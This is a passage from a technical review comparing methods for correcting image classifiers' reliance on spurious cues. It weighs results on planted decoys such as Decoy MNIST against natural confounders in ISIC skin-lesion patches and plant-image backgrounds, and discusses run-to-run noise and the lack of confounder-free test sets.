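Noise is a problem for the natural data too. Across runs, Rand-R4's accuracy on the worse plant class had a standard deviation of 29 points, more than the gap between the best and worst corrections. Two random rankings of seven methods correlate at 0.5 or higher more than one time in ten. The two studies also aren't independent, since they share two authors and several methods. Each team's own methods ranked highest on both kinds of data. If a team tunes its own methods more carefully than the rest, that alone would make the rankings agree.

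One disagreement looks more systematic. RRR beat the guaranteed range by about two points with the small patch on digits, but the guaranteed range beat RRR on both ISIC and the plants in both studies, by between four and eight points. Only the gap on the plants in Heo and colleagues' study is large compared with the variation between runs. The two methods ranked in the same order on Heo and colleagues' half-image decoy as on the natural data, so a larger decoy may be a better stand-in for natural confounders.

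Gains on decoys poorly predicted how much a correction would help with confounders that nobody had planted. In Heo and colleagues' study, the best method raised worst-group accuracy by 85 points on the decoy, 12 on ISIC and 25 on the plant dataset. In Ghitu and colleagues' study, the best gains were 72 points on Decoy MNIST, 26 on ISIC and 30 on the plant dataset.

The same method can also succeed in different ways. Ghitu and colleagues measured how much the input gradient could vary when the masked pixels changed, then divided the variation in the masked region by the variation in the rest of the image. On Decoy MNIST, Cert-R4 cut this ratio from 1.5 to 0.02, so it stabilised the decoy's influence much more than the digit's. On the plants, the variation in the masked region fell about 45-fold but the ratio stayed at about 0.91, so the variation on the leaf must have fallen by about as much.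 Cert-R4 seems to have smoothed the whole network there, rather than only its response to the background.

### Natural confounders as an answer key

Nobody has a full list of the cues in natural data. The ISIC masks cover the patches, but researchers noticed the dark corners and the smaller scale of the patched images only later. Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that when a model has several shortcuts, suppressing one can make it rely more on another. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue that it is mainly a problem of identifying the cues and drawing the masks. That is a fair defence of their method, but it also means that a correction can suppress the masked cues completely and still leave the model right for the wrong reasons.

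Verifying that a model has adopted a natural cue is also harder, because the cue rarely varies independently of other features. Patched and unpatched lesions also differ in scale, so the gap between 96.5% and 55.9% in Heo and colleagues' uncorrected network can't be attributed entirely to the patch.

The lack of a test set without the confounder makes results ambiguous. Schramowski and colleagues also corrected a network that recognised horses in PASCAL VOC by their source tag. The explanations stopped highlighting the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Horse images in the test set also had the tag, so the drop could have come from no longer using it, or from the penalty damaging the network's ability to recognise animals.

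No malignant image in ISIC has a patch. The collection therefore can't show how often a network that has learned to associate patches with "benign" would make its most dangerous mistake, which is to classify a cancer as benign because there is a patch next to it. "Worst group" in these studies means the worst of three groups, and the missing fourth could be worse than any of them. Researchers could paste patches onto malignant images and count how many predictions change to "benign", as Adebayo and colleagues did with hospital tags. But they would then be planting the cue themselves, and would have to check that the network responds to a pasted patch as it does to a real one.
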